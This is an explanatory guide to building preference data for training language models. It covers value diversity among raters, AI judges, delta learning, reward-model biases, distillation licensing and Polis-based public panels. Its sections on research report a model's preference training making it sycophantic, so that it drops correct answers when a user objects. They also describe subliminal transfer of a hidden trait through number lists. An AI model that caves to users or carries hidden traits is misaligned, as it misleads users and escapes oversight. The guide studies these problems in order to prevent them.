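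In every country, people's scores varied widely on both scales. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 leading models, whose English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of participants' scores fell in the region the models covered.

The other 59% of people don't necessarily dislike what models currently write. Many people were evidently content with the standard Llama answer, which participants chose 61% of the time in the United States and 35% of the time in India. The main analysis reasonably left out all of these cases, because that answer often gave participants a second secular or self-expressive option, which tilted the results.

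The narrow range of answers matters more for collecting data. Developers normally produce candidate answers by asking a model the same question several times. If one answer in 25 expresses traditional values, a set of four independent answers will include at least one such answer about 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴), which matches the average Zhang and colleagues found across models. Survival values appeared in 30% of sets. Making the models choose their words more randomly didn't reliably help, because different wording can express the same values.

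One solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which the developer asks a model to write all four answers at once and tells it that they should represent diverse values. Once the model has written a traditional answer, it is less likely to write another. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a survival answer to 53%, although the instruction didn't mention either type.

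The team then tested whether a model could learn from the more varied answers. They took PRISM's prompts, had an AI judge choose the more traditional answer in each pair, and trained a small Llama model on the results with DPO. They compared the trained model with the original, so a win rate of 50% would mean that it had learned nothing:

| Source of the candidate answers | Win rate on traditional values |
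|---|---|
| One model, independent answers | 49% |
| PRISM's original answers from 21 models | 56% |
| One model, negatively correlated answers | 81% |

The same AI judge chose the training answers and scored the final model, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a preference when the answers differ enough, but not that people would like the result. It also covers only two scales, and the researchers consider it weaker evidence than their finding about existing methods.

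Any developer can use this technique, since it needs only one model and a short instruction. Meta used it to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. A team that can't pay raters can start with this dataset.

Even several public datasets together have gaps, though. For *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), researchers tried to collect 4,000 pairs of answers for each value on a long list, using only pairs in which one answer clearly fitted the value better. They searched six public collections, including Community Alignment, but found enough pairs for only 49 values and had to drop the rest.

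### Measuring agreement and auditing the work

To measure agreement, a developer has to give the same comparison to more than one person. OpenAI's training contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If p is the share of raters who prefer answer 1, the chance that two random raters agree is

p² + (1 − p)².

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If every comparison were equally divisive and nobody declared a tie, 73% agreement would mean that about 84% of people preferred one answer and 16% the other.

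OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, without the screening test, to see whether its results depended on particular people. These new contractors agreed with each other 77% of the time and also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. OpenAI also trained reward models on the judgments of some of its contractors and tested how well the models predicted the choices of the others. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose judgments were in the training data, so the models had learned more than the quirks of particular contractors. These tests provide little evidence about the preferences of people who would never sign up with those vendors.

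Raters may disagree because they are careless, because the guidelines are unclear, or because they want different things. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) argues that developers too often assume carelessness. It cites an analysis of two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were plain mistakes.

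A developer that takes a majority vote and deletes the individual judgments can no longer tell why raters disagreed. Most public datasets have the same problem, because they contain only one judgment per prompt or an already combined result. Community Alignment is an exception, with judgments from at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts. A smaller developer could collect that many judgments per prompt for a few hundred contested prompts and use a single rater for each of the rest.

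Audits should catch inattention without punishing unusual opinions. Meta's annotators began with ten practice tasks, some of which contained a hidden test. One prompt might ask for a school science essay, and the four answers would be an essay, a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. Meta removed anyone who failed two of these tests. It also reviewed samples of people's written explanations. A group of annotators could start the real work only after it had passed 85% of its tests and at least 85% of its explanations were acceptable. In total, Meta removed more than 350 people for repeated failures.

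### Who does the work now

Outsiders know little about who does this work now. Xu and colleagues cite a review that found the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. The best public description of OpenAI's contractors is still a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered. About 44% of respondents were Filipino or Bangladeshi and 17% were American. Three-quarters were under 35, and nobody was over 64.

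The work seems to be moving towards better-paid and more specialised people. Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and that developers also pay people to write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Meta's vendor paid between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education, and 42% of the American annotators had at least some graduate education. These are only two pieces of evidence, and neither shows how many experts the leading laboratories employ.

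The reason for the change is that most people can tell which of two birthday poems they prefer, but few can find the error in a long proof or a large program. Experts are worth their price for technical questions like these. But a cardiologist has no special authority on whether to lend money to a brother, and people with advanced degrees may share opinions on personal questions that other people don't. A developer that uses experts for technical answers should therefore recruit a broader group for questions about values.

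Ziems and colleagues note that people who test models for harmful behaviour may spend long periods with disturbing material, which could affect their mental health. Contractors who compare answers about self-harm also have to read bad ones, so a developer should let them opt out and limit how much of this material each person sees.

Contractors can also paste the two answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The developer then pays for a human opinion but gets one from an unknown AI model. PRISM discouraged participants from using language models to write their survey responses, and Meta removed annotators it suspected of using AI for their explanations. But a contractor who copies only a choice between two answers leaves no text to examine for signs of AI use.

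Reliable figures on how often contractors use language models to do preference work are hard to find. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers on whether they had seen crowdworkers using language models and what signs had revealed it.

Some projects have written rules about raters' use of outside tools. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes preference data that people and AI models labelled together, and its guidelines for human annotators mentioned both language models and web search. It makes sense for raters to look up facts that an answer depends on. For questions of taste or morals, a developer should ask raters to decide without these tools, because it is paying for their own judgment.

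### Whose survey answers the models give

Researchers have tried to find out whose opinions end up in a model by giving it opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and recorded the probability each model gave to each option.

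They then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Their measure gives a perfect match a score of 1 and gives partial credit for answers close to the group's. Suppose a question has four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group chooses "a great deal". A model that always chooses the second option scores 0.67, and one that always chooses the last scores 0.

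The table compares davinci, an OpenAI model trained only to predict text, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI also trained on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Liberal | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The feedback-trained model was further from all four groups, but the gap grew most for conservatives and people with low incomes. It also tended to put more than 99% of the probability on a single option, such as approval of President Biden's performance, even though Democrats were divided on that question. All nine models poorly matched the views of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

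The groups closest to OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled its contractors in some respects, such as education. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the contractors' opinions caused the shift, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed which data and contractors it used for its commercial models. AI21's feedback-trained model showed no similar shift.

Durmus and another team then studied the same question for opinions around the world, again using existing surveys, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Later work has cast doubt on this way of measuring a model's values. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that a model's multiple-choice answers often don't match the values in its ordinary replies. A poll about the importance of religion also doesn't show what people want from a chatbot when they ask for help with a wedding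 toast. For these reasons, Zhang's team used ordinary prompts and replies, and still found that the models' values were much more uniform than people's.

*Value Drifts* (2025) followed models through post-training and found that they got most of their values from the example answers they were trained to imitate. Later training on widely used preference datasets changed those values very little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values. Preference training could shift a model's values considerably when the answers differed more clearly in the values they expressed.

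This fits well with Zhang's findings about similar answers. Developers might recruit a balanced group of raters and still release a model with the values of whoever wrote its example answers. Developers should therefore check those examples as carefully as the comparisons, particularly if they copied them from another company's model.

### Combining the judgments of people who disagree

Even when the answers differ and the raters are careful, the developer has to combine their judgments. Suppose 80% of the raters belong to group A and 20% to group B. In group A, 70% prefer answer 1, which suggests lending the money, while in group B only 30% do. The share of all raters who prefer answer 1 is

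0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 62% preference rate corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49. But the two groups might be equally large among the people who will use the model.

| People judging | Prefer answer 1 | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 70% | 0.85 |
| Group B | 30% | −0.85 |
| The raters (80% A, 20% B) | 62% | 0.49 |
| A population split evenly | 50% | 0 |

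The combined figures describe neither group. The gap is zero even though most members of both groups have a preference. Two random raters from this pool would agree only 53% of the time, so a developer looking only at the agreement rate might blame careless work.

Training can turn a modest majority into a nearly universal answer. In DPO with β at 0.1, a gap of 0.49 multiplies the odds of answer 1 by about e^4.9, or 134. A model that initially gave both answers equally often would then give answer 1 more than 99% of the time. Real training rarely reaches this ideal result exactly, but this effect may be one way a model becomes as one-sided as text-davinci-003 was about President Biden.

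The developer can correct the proportions by weighting each judgment from group A by 50/80 = 0.625 and each one from group B by 50/20 = 2.5, which brings the combined rate to 50%. By Kish's formula, 1,000 judgments weighted this way are about as informative as 640 from a balanced pool.

To reweight the raters' answers, the developer must know which groups matter, have recorded who belongs to them and have enough raters in each. Even then, raters may not be typical of their group. A 70-year-old who does online piecework, for example, may be quite unlike other 70-year-olds. Reweighting also can't add an answer that no rater saw. Someone still has to choose the target proportions. They could match the national population, the people expected to use the model or the people the model's answers will affect, and these could give different results.

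PRISM shows how an average can mislead. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting small groups of participants choose one model for everybody. When 100 white participants chose, the average rating across the whole population tended to be higher than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. No choice pleased everyone, and in the American sample even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared beside three others.

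Xu and colleagues recommend keeping each person's judgments and training reward models that can represent several groups' preferences. They also suggest measuring "minority regret", which is how much worse off a smaller group is with the shared model than with one trained for that group. This requires profiles like PRISM's, which the developer has to protect because they link people's backgrounds to their opinions on sensitive subjects.

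The disagreement sometimes matters less if both groups prefer a third answer. For example, a new reply about the brother could ask whether he repaid the earlier loans and how the user would feel if he never repaid this one. To find out whether both groups prefer it to either original, the developer has to write it, show it to them and look at each group's results separately.

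## Using other AI models as the judges

A developer can also have AI models produce its preference data, usually in one of three ways:

- An AI judge reads two answers and picks the better one.
- A published reward model gives every answer a score, and the developer pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one.
- A strong model and a weak model answer the same prompt, and the developer labels the strong model's answer as better without checking it. Researchers call this delta learning.

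These methods cost far less than human raters and can considerably improve a model's results in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They also pass on habits and values from the models that supply the answers and judgments, and a developer may not be able to find those habits by reading the data.

### Labelling a pair without people

Suppose a developer wants preference data for the question "Should I lend my brother money?" It sends an AI judge the question, two answers and instructions such as "Choose the more helpful answer." Some developers give the judge a constitution, a written list of principles to apply when it compares answers.

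In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese preference dataset with an AI judge. GPT-4 wrote prompts on 724 university subjects, and 65 models answered each one. Judging every pair of answers would have taken 2,080 comparisons per prompt, so the researchers sorted the answers into five groups by similarity and kept one from each. GPT-4 then compared these two at a time, scoring both for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. The researchers had also tried having models score each answer separately, but the models often gave identical scores to answers that differed only slightly.

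AI judges tend to favour the answer in a particular position. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 make each comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and averaged the scores. Swapping doesn't remove biases unrelated to position. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, cite evidence that judges also prefer longer answers and answers from models similar to themselves.

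A reward model usually needs no instructions. It scores each answer separately, so eight answers take eight steps, while comparing every pair would take 28.

Delta learning, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025, relies on the fact that a preferred answer only has to be better than the rejected one. It pairs answers from a larger and a smaller model in the same family, and it needs no judge because the larger model usually writes the better answer.

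### How Ai2 made Olmo 3's preference data

Ai2 used both delta learning and an AI judge for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for everyday conversation. It made about 260,000 pairs:

- In 125,000 delta pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. Both are open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with about 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters.
- For another 125,000 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models.
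- The remaining 10,000 pairs came from conversations with several turns. AI models wrote the earlier turns, then a stronger and a weaker model each wrote a final reply.

Most of the prompts came from existing collections. Ai2 limited WildChat to 35% of the mix, and a footnote in its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), implies that it did so after reading WildChat prompts at length.

At first, Ai2 replaced its old judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1 and collected answers from newer models, but the results were no better than with the data it had made for Olmo 2. The team suspected that the new models were all so good that the preferred and rejected answers hardly differed. It then included answers from weak models in each set and always used the worst answer as the rejected one.

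The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter model scored, on average, across nine benchmarks after training on each kind of data.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Olmo 2's data | 55.5 |
| New judge and newer models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta pairs only | 57.6 |
| Delta pairs and judged pairs | 60.4 |

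Delta pairs helped more with mathematics, and judged pairs helped more with following precise instructions, which may be why the combination did best. On one instruction-following test, training on delta pairs alone made the model worse than it was before preference training. But these benchmarks mostly measure ability, so a model could do well on them and still flatter its users or give one-sided advice about family loans.

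Both methods favoured long answers. The preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the delta pairs. For the conversational prompts, Ai2 kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered the model's scores on some mathematics tests, but Ai2's staff almost always preferred the shorter answers. The model trained on these pairs also performed better after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

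### Where delta learning fails

Length is easy to correct for because developers can count tokens. Other differences between two models are harder to spot, and a model in training can learn those instead of what makes an answer good.

In October 2026, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues investigated this problem in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started with an Ai2 dataset in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models, always labelling the larger model's answer as better. All six models they first trained improved on average with the original data. With answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B instead, three got worse, and the other three either stayed the same or improved much less.

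Other pairs of models did little better. For a small Olmo 2 model, the original data raised the average score on four tests by 4.8 percentage points, while data from single pairs lowered it by 0.1 points on average.

The researchers explain this with a simple formula. Suppose a feature such as bullet points appears in a share p of the larger model's answers and a share q of the smaller model's answers. Someone who looked only at that feature could identify the preferred answer with accuracy

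1/2 + |p − q| / 2.

When the larger model's answer is always labeled as the better one, bullet points can give away the label. If the larger model uses them in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, is right 70% of the time. More data won't help, because the same two models write every pair. Bullet points become a less reliable clue when many models contribute and each one's answers sometimes win and sometimes lose.

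The clues in real data can be very strong. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B, whereas the preferred answer was longer in only 55% of the original pairs. The researchers also gave a simple classifier only the formatting features, such as bold type and hash signs, of answers to school mathematics problems. Given one answer from each of two Olmo 2 models, whose answers were about equally long, it ranked the two correctly 83% of the time. For another pair of models, it was right almost every time.

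During training on single-pair data, the models became very good at telling preferred answers from rejected ones without improving much on the benchmarks. This suggests they were learning these clues. The researchers couldn't find and remove every clue and retrain, so they haven't proved that the clues caused the poor results.

To add variety, they sorted nine models into three levels by benchmark score and took the two answers in each pair from different levels, without using a judge. Three of the four trained models gained more than they had from single pairs. The small Gemma 2 model's average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. The results were still well below those from the original judged data.

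Delta learning worked better for Ai2, whose delta pairs alone did about as well as its judged pairs. It is hard to say why, because the two projects used different models and prompts. Both got their best results from data that included answers from many models, so a team that can't afford a judge should use several pairs of models. It should also check whether a simple classifier can predict the labels from formatting alone.

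### How a teacher's sycophancy reaches the student

In August 2026, researchers at Stanford and Columbia found that Olmo 3's preference training had also made it more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, which is more harmful than adding unwanted bullet points.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured sycophantic agreement using 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They chose questions that every model in the study answered correctly. A simulated user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The sycophantic agreement rate is the percentage of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over the 11 objections.

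The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. The final reinforcement learning stage made little difference. The researchers then trained models on each main part of the preference data separately. Training on delta pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on judged pairs alone raised the rate less than half as much as the full dataset did.

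The likely reason is that Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Larger models were often more sycophantic in this study, and delta learning always marks the larger model's answer as preferred. Ai2 meant to reward better answers, but it also consistently rewarded the more sycophantic of the two models.

To test this explanation, the researchers had nine models from the Qwen, Olmo and Llama families answer the delta prompts again. They used these answers to train 15 new models, pairing teachers from the same family each time. They then compared each student's sycophancy with

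ln(s_C / s_R),

where s_C is the sycophancy rate of the teacher that wrote the preferred answers and s_R is the rate of the one that wrote the rejected answers. Two equally sycophantic teachers give ln(1) = 0, and the teachers Ai2 used give ln(22.5), or about 3.1. This number accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy (R² = 0.76).

The logarithm comes from DPO's scores, which are themselves based on the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Suppose teacher C writes all the preferred answers and teacher R all the rejected ones. The scores that best explain the labels are then the logarithm of

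probability under teacher C / probability under teacher R.

Training therefore makes the student more like C and less like R, possibly even on subjects the data doesn't cover. The ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates is a rough substitute for the ratio of these probabilities.

The most convincing test was to reverse the labels on the delta pairs, so that Qwen3-0.6B's answers became the preferred ones. The student's sycophancy then fell from its starting rate of 12% to 0.6%. The same pairs with their original labels had raised it to 35%, so the prompts alone can't explain the increase. Reversing the labels isn't a practical remedy, because it also trains the model to prefer worse answers.

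The increase in sycophancy seems to come more from the comparison between answers than from the preferred answers themselves. A model trained only to imitate the preferred answers in Olmo 3's data showed less than half the increase. Six other methods that train on both preferred and rejected answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. The original judged data for Tulu 3, Ai2's earlier model, had slightly reduced sycophancy, but replacing the answers with ones from the two Qwen models more than doubled sycophancy.

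### Why filtering didn't help

Reading Olmo 3's preference data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact. None of those showed the model wrongly giving in. An AI judge also found that preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%).

To find the pairs responsible, Blank and colleagues recorded the numbers the model computes while processing text, before and after DPO. They treated the average change on their test questions as the direction of increasing sycophancy. For every training pair, they then calculated the difference between the model's numbers for the preferred and rejected answers, and removed the pairs whose differences pointed most closely in that direction. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs with this method had reduced another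 unwanted behaviour by 63%, but removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

They also tried selecting the most sycophantic pairs. They scored each pair by how much an instruction describing sycophancy raised a model's probability of giving the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Under Ai2's training settings, the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made a student model no more sycophantic than 25,000 random pairs did.

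The effect apparently builds up over the whole dataset, with each pair contributing only a little. About 75,000 random delta pairs were enough to reproduce Olmo 3's full sycophancy, so a developer could discard more than 70% of the preference data and still have the problem. This makes filters less dependable. Ai2 had filtered its example answers for signs of Chinese political values, for instance, but such a filter only catches what appears in the text.

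Blank and colleagues compare their result with subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In one of Cloud's experiments, a teacher model told to love owls wrote lists of numbers. A student model trained on the lists then named owls as its favourite animal much more often, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect largely depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model.

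Olmo 3's sycophancy came from teachers in another model family, which is a more common situation for a small developer. But its training data consisted of ordinary answers, which might have passed on the sycophancy through recognisable wording that the tests missed. That is much less likely with Cloud's lists of numbers.

The study covers only student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one form of sycophancy. Models can also learn to flatter from user ratings, so avoiding delta learning wouldn't fully prevent sycophancy. The researchers recommend using teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, which in practice could mean having a judge choose from a large pool of models. A developer could also put the 11 objections to its teachers before generating any data, which would take very little compute compared with retraining the student.

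### The values of published reward models

A developer that downloads a reward model also gets its values, some of which come from pretraining rather than preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models. They had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

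Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. One developer trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

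The researchers found the same difference in the original language models, before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models, using the same data for each starting model. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to substantially reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma, and that didn't close the gap between either of them and Qwen.

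Testing reward models on one-word answers shows that their values don't come only from the people who supplied their training data, so a developer should find out which language model a reward model was built on before using it. The test is artificial, though, and doesn't show how a reward model would score advice about lending money to a brother.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the American opinion polls that Santurkar and colleagues had used. The reward models differed in how closely they matched public opinion overall, but they ranked demographic groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings (1 would mean identical rankings). The models best matched people from the American South and those with less formal education, which is quite different from what Santurkar's team found for OpenAI's models. Telling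 the reward models to take a particular group's point of view didn't overcome these biases.

Popular benchmarks are little help in choosing a reward model for its values. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 27 reward models and found that a high benchmark score didn't guarantee less social bias. The leading models preferred text that contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but text that supported stereotypes about gender and profession. These tendencies cancelled out when averaged, giving a bias close to zero.

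### Why agreement between models proves little

Jin and colleagues tested AI judges by asking three PhD students and six models to judge the same 300 pairs of answers.

| Judges compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 77–80% |
| A person and a model | 74–90% |
| Two models | 90–96% |

The researchers concluded that AI judgments reliably reflect human preferences. The agreement between people and models somewhat supports this, at least for people like these students. The very high agreement between models is much weaker evidence.

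Suppose two judges each choose the answer that most people prefer 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on

0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of the pairs. To agree 92% of the time, each would have to be right about 96% of the time. But judges that make the same mistakes can agree that often with much lower accuracy. Two identical copies of a bad judge would agree on everything.

The published figures suggest that the models share many of their disagreements with people. GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B each disagreed with one of the students on about 21% of the pairs, but they agreed with each other on about 93%. If we ignore ties and the few invalid judgments, both models must have disagreed with that student on the same 17% or so of the pairs. If their disagreements had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 4%. The student may have had unusual tastes, but asking a third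 model wouldn't show whether that was the case.

AI judges are likely to share mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text, and sometimes on other models' answers. Many also prefer long answers. A majority vote can remove occasional errors, but it will repeat any bias that most of the judges share.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A developer can use a fairly small number of human judgments to estimate and correct an AI judge's bias. Suppose it has 20,000 pairs and calls the longer answer in each pair A. The judge prefers A in 64% of them. The developer then picks 500 pairs at random and asks people to judge those too. On this sample, the judge prefers A 65% of the time and people prefer it 58% of the time, so the judge favours long answers by about seven percentage points. The corrected estimate for all 20,000 pairs is

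64% − (65% − 58%) = 57%.

This is slightly below the people's figure of 58%. The judge preferred A a little more often in the sample than in the full set, which suggests the sample happened to contain a few too many pairs in which A was better.

Including the judge can make the estimate more precise than using the 58% from people alone. With 500 human judgments, the standard error of the 58% is about 2.2 percentage points. If the judge disagrees with people on 15% of pairs, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 1.7 points. The advantage disappears when the judge and people disagree on about a quarter of pairs. In Jin and colleagues' test, disagreement between people and models ranged from about 10% to 26%, so a developer should measure it before assuming a judge will help.

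Knowing the correct average doesn't fix the individual labels used in training. Xia and colleagues solve this by applying the same subtraction to the average penalty that DPO tries to reduce:

corrected penalty = J_all − (J_checked − H_checked).

J_all is the penalty on the whole dataset using the judge's labels. J_checked is the penalty on the human-checked pairs using the judge's labels, and H_checked is the penalty on the same pairs using the people's labels. If the judge and the people agree on every checked pair, the part in brackets is zero and there is no correction. If the judge tends to favor longer answers, the correction reduces the reward for length during training. The method can also reweight the checked pairs when their answers came from a different model than the rest.

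The researchers tested the method by randomly reversing 40% of the labels in a dataset, then restoring the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. On one task, writing positive film reviews, a model trained with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels beat the starting model 84% of the time. The corrected method raised this to 93%, close to the 96% reached when all the labels were correct.

This result is promising, but the test was quite unlike correcting a real judge. The errors in the test were random, whereas a judge that favours long answers makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly. The "correct" labels for the film reviews also came from GPT-4o mini rather than people.

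A developer should also check enough pairs for each type of question, because a judge might prefer answers that are too long for medical questions and too short for casual ones, yet appear unbiased on average. The correction moves the labels towards the opinions of the people who checked the pairs, so the developer has to recruit them as carefully as any other raters.

A team with a small set of human judgments can also expand it without using an AI judge. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) converted the answers in 1,000 human-labelled pairs into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then changed these numbers slightly to make new pairs. Reward models trained on the expanded data did better on standard tests than those trained with extra answers that AI models had written and judged. However, this method can't add opinions that were missing from the original pairs.

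### Whether the teacher's owner allows it

Training one model on another model's outputs is a form of distillation. Delta learning clearly involves this, and using an AI judge arguably does too, since the judge's verdicts are also outputs. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms both restrict using outputs to build competing models. A general chatbot would probably count as a competitor and a tool for sorting a charity's letters probably wouldn't, but many projects fall in between. A developer should settle this in writing before generating 100,000 judgments.

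Open models usually have fewer restrictions, but their licences differ. Qwen3 is under the Apache 2.0 licence, so developers can train other models on Qwen3's answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence also allows this, but anyone who distributes the resulting model has to start its name with "Llama". When Ai2 collected example answers for Olmo 3, it removed those with non-commercial or unclear licences.

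Distillation also became a dispute between the US and China in 2026. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). A US official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had been catching up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

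The dispute matters to small developers because Alibaba makes the Qwen models that Ai2 used as teachers. If Alibaba trained those models partly on American ones, some of Olmo 3's behavior could have come from a company that Ai2 never dealt with, and Ai2 would struggle to trace it. A developer can at least record which models wrote and judged each answer, so it can replace the affected pairs and retrain if one of its teachers becomes a legal problem.

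## Asking a panel of the public

When a developer gives its AI judge a constitution to follow, its own staff usually write the principles. Even a developer without customers could instead ask a deliberative panel, a group recruited to reflect some population. The panel's members consider how a model should behave and then vote or agree on principles.

Running a panel takes seven steps:

1. Choose the population, such as the adults of one country or the people a town hall serves.
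2. Recruit a sample of that population.
3. Tell the participants what they need to know about the model.
4. Let them discuss the questions, vote on them, or both.
5. Combine their views into a shorter list.
6. Turn the list into training material.
7. Check whether the trained model behaves as the panel wanted.

Participants control only part of the fourth step. Organisers make the decisions in the other steps, and each decision can omit or change something the participants wanted.

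### A thousand Americans and one chatbot

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* what they believe was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. Anthropic ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit.

A survey company recruited about 1,000 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but it couldn't balance the sample by race. The team admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted a lot of spam. In March 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter excluded a large part of the public, including people who may still encounter a chatbot when they contact a bank or a benefits office.

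Participants used Polis, an open-source tool for collecting opinions. It showed them short statements about what the AI should do, one at a time, and they chose to agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes they could add a statement of their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. That is an average of about 38 votes each if there were 1,002 participants, as the paper reports, or 35 if there were 1,094, the total of its two opinion groups. The team then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

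The process involved little deliberation. Participants didn't discuss the statements with each other or see examples of a model's answers, and the researchers later suggested adding both.

The team also wrote 21 statements to start the voting, because pilot participants who were given no examples were often confused. Seven of these came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues thought the 21 probably had little effect on the result, since people had 275 statements to vote on. But at least four reached the final constitution almost word for word, including one about being helpful and one about not endorsing torture. They belong there because participants voted for them, but an organiser who supplies examples should expect some of them to appear in the result as public opinion.

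### How Polis ranks statements

Polis first sorts participants into groups that vote alike, without using their age, religion or income. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis*, the software makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It fills each blank with the average vote on that statement. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people with similar votes are close together, and divides them into two to five groups.

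For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

agreement rate = (1 + agree votes in the group) / (2 + all votes in the group).

The added 1 and 2 set the rate at one half when nobody in the group has voted, and they keep a few early votes from producing an extreme rate. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the rate. Polis multiplies the groups' rates together to get the statement's group-aware consensus.

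Suppose there are two groups, one of 100 people and one of 50, and everybody votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 100 | Agree in group of 50 | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 20 | 73% | 0.89 × 0.40 = 0.36 |
| Y | 70 | 35 | 70% | 0.70 × 0.69 = 0.48 |

X would win an ordinary vote, but most of the smaller group doesn't agree with it. Polis ranks Y first because it has solid support in both groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a guide from the organisation behind Polis, points out that even one small group can keep a statement from scoring well by uniting against it.

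Multiplying the rates also gives each member of a small group more influence. One more vote for a statement raises the rate by about two percentage points in the group of 50, but by one point in the group of 100. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this has an odd result. A group of 70 people and a group of 30 vote on a statement, and 60 of the 100 people support it. If 60% of each group supports it, it scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If all 30 people in the small group support it and only 30 of the 70 in the large group do, it scores 0.43. Polis therefore ranks the statement higher in the second case, even though most of the larger group doesn't support it. Remesh, another platform, uses the lowest group's rate as the score, so it would rank the statement higher in the first case.

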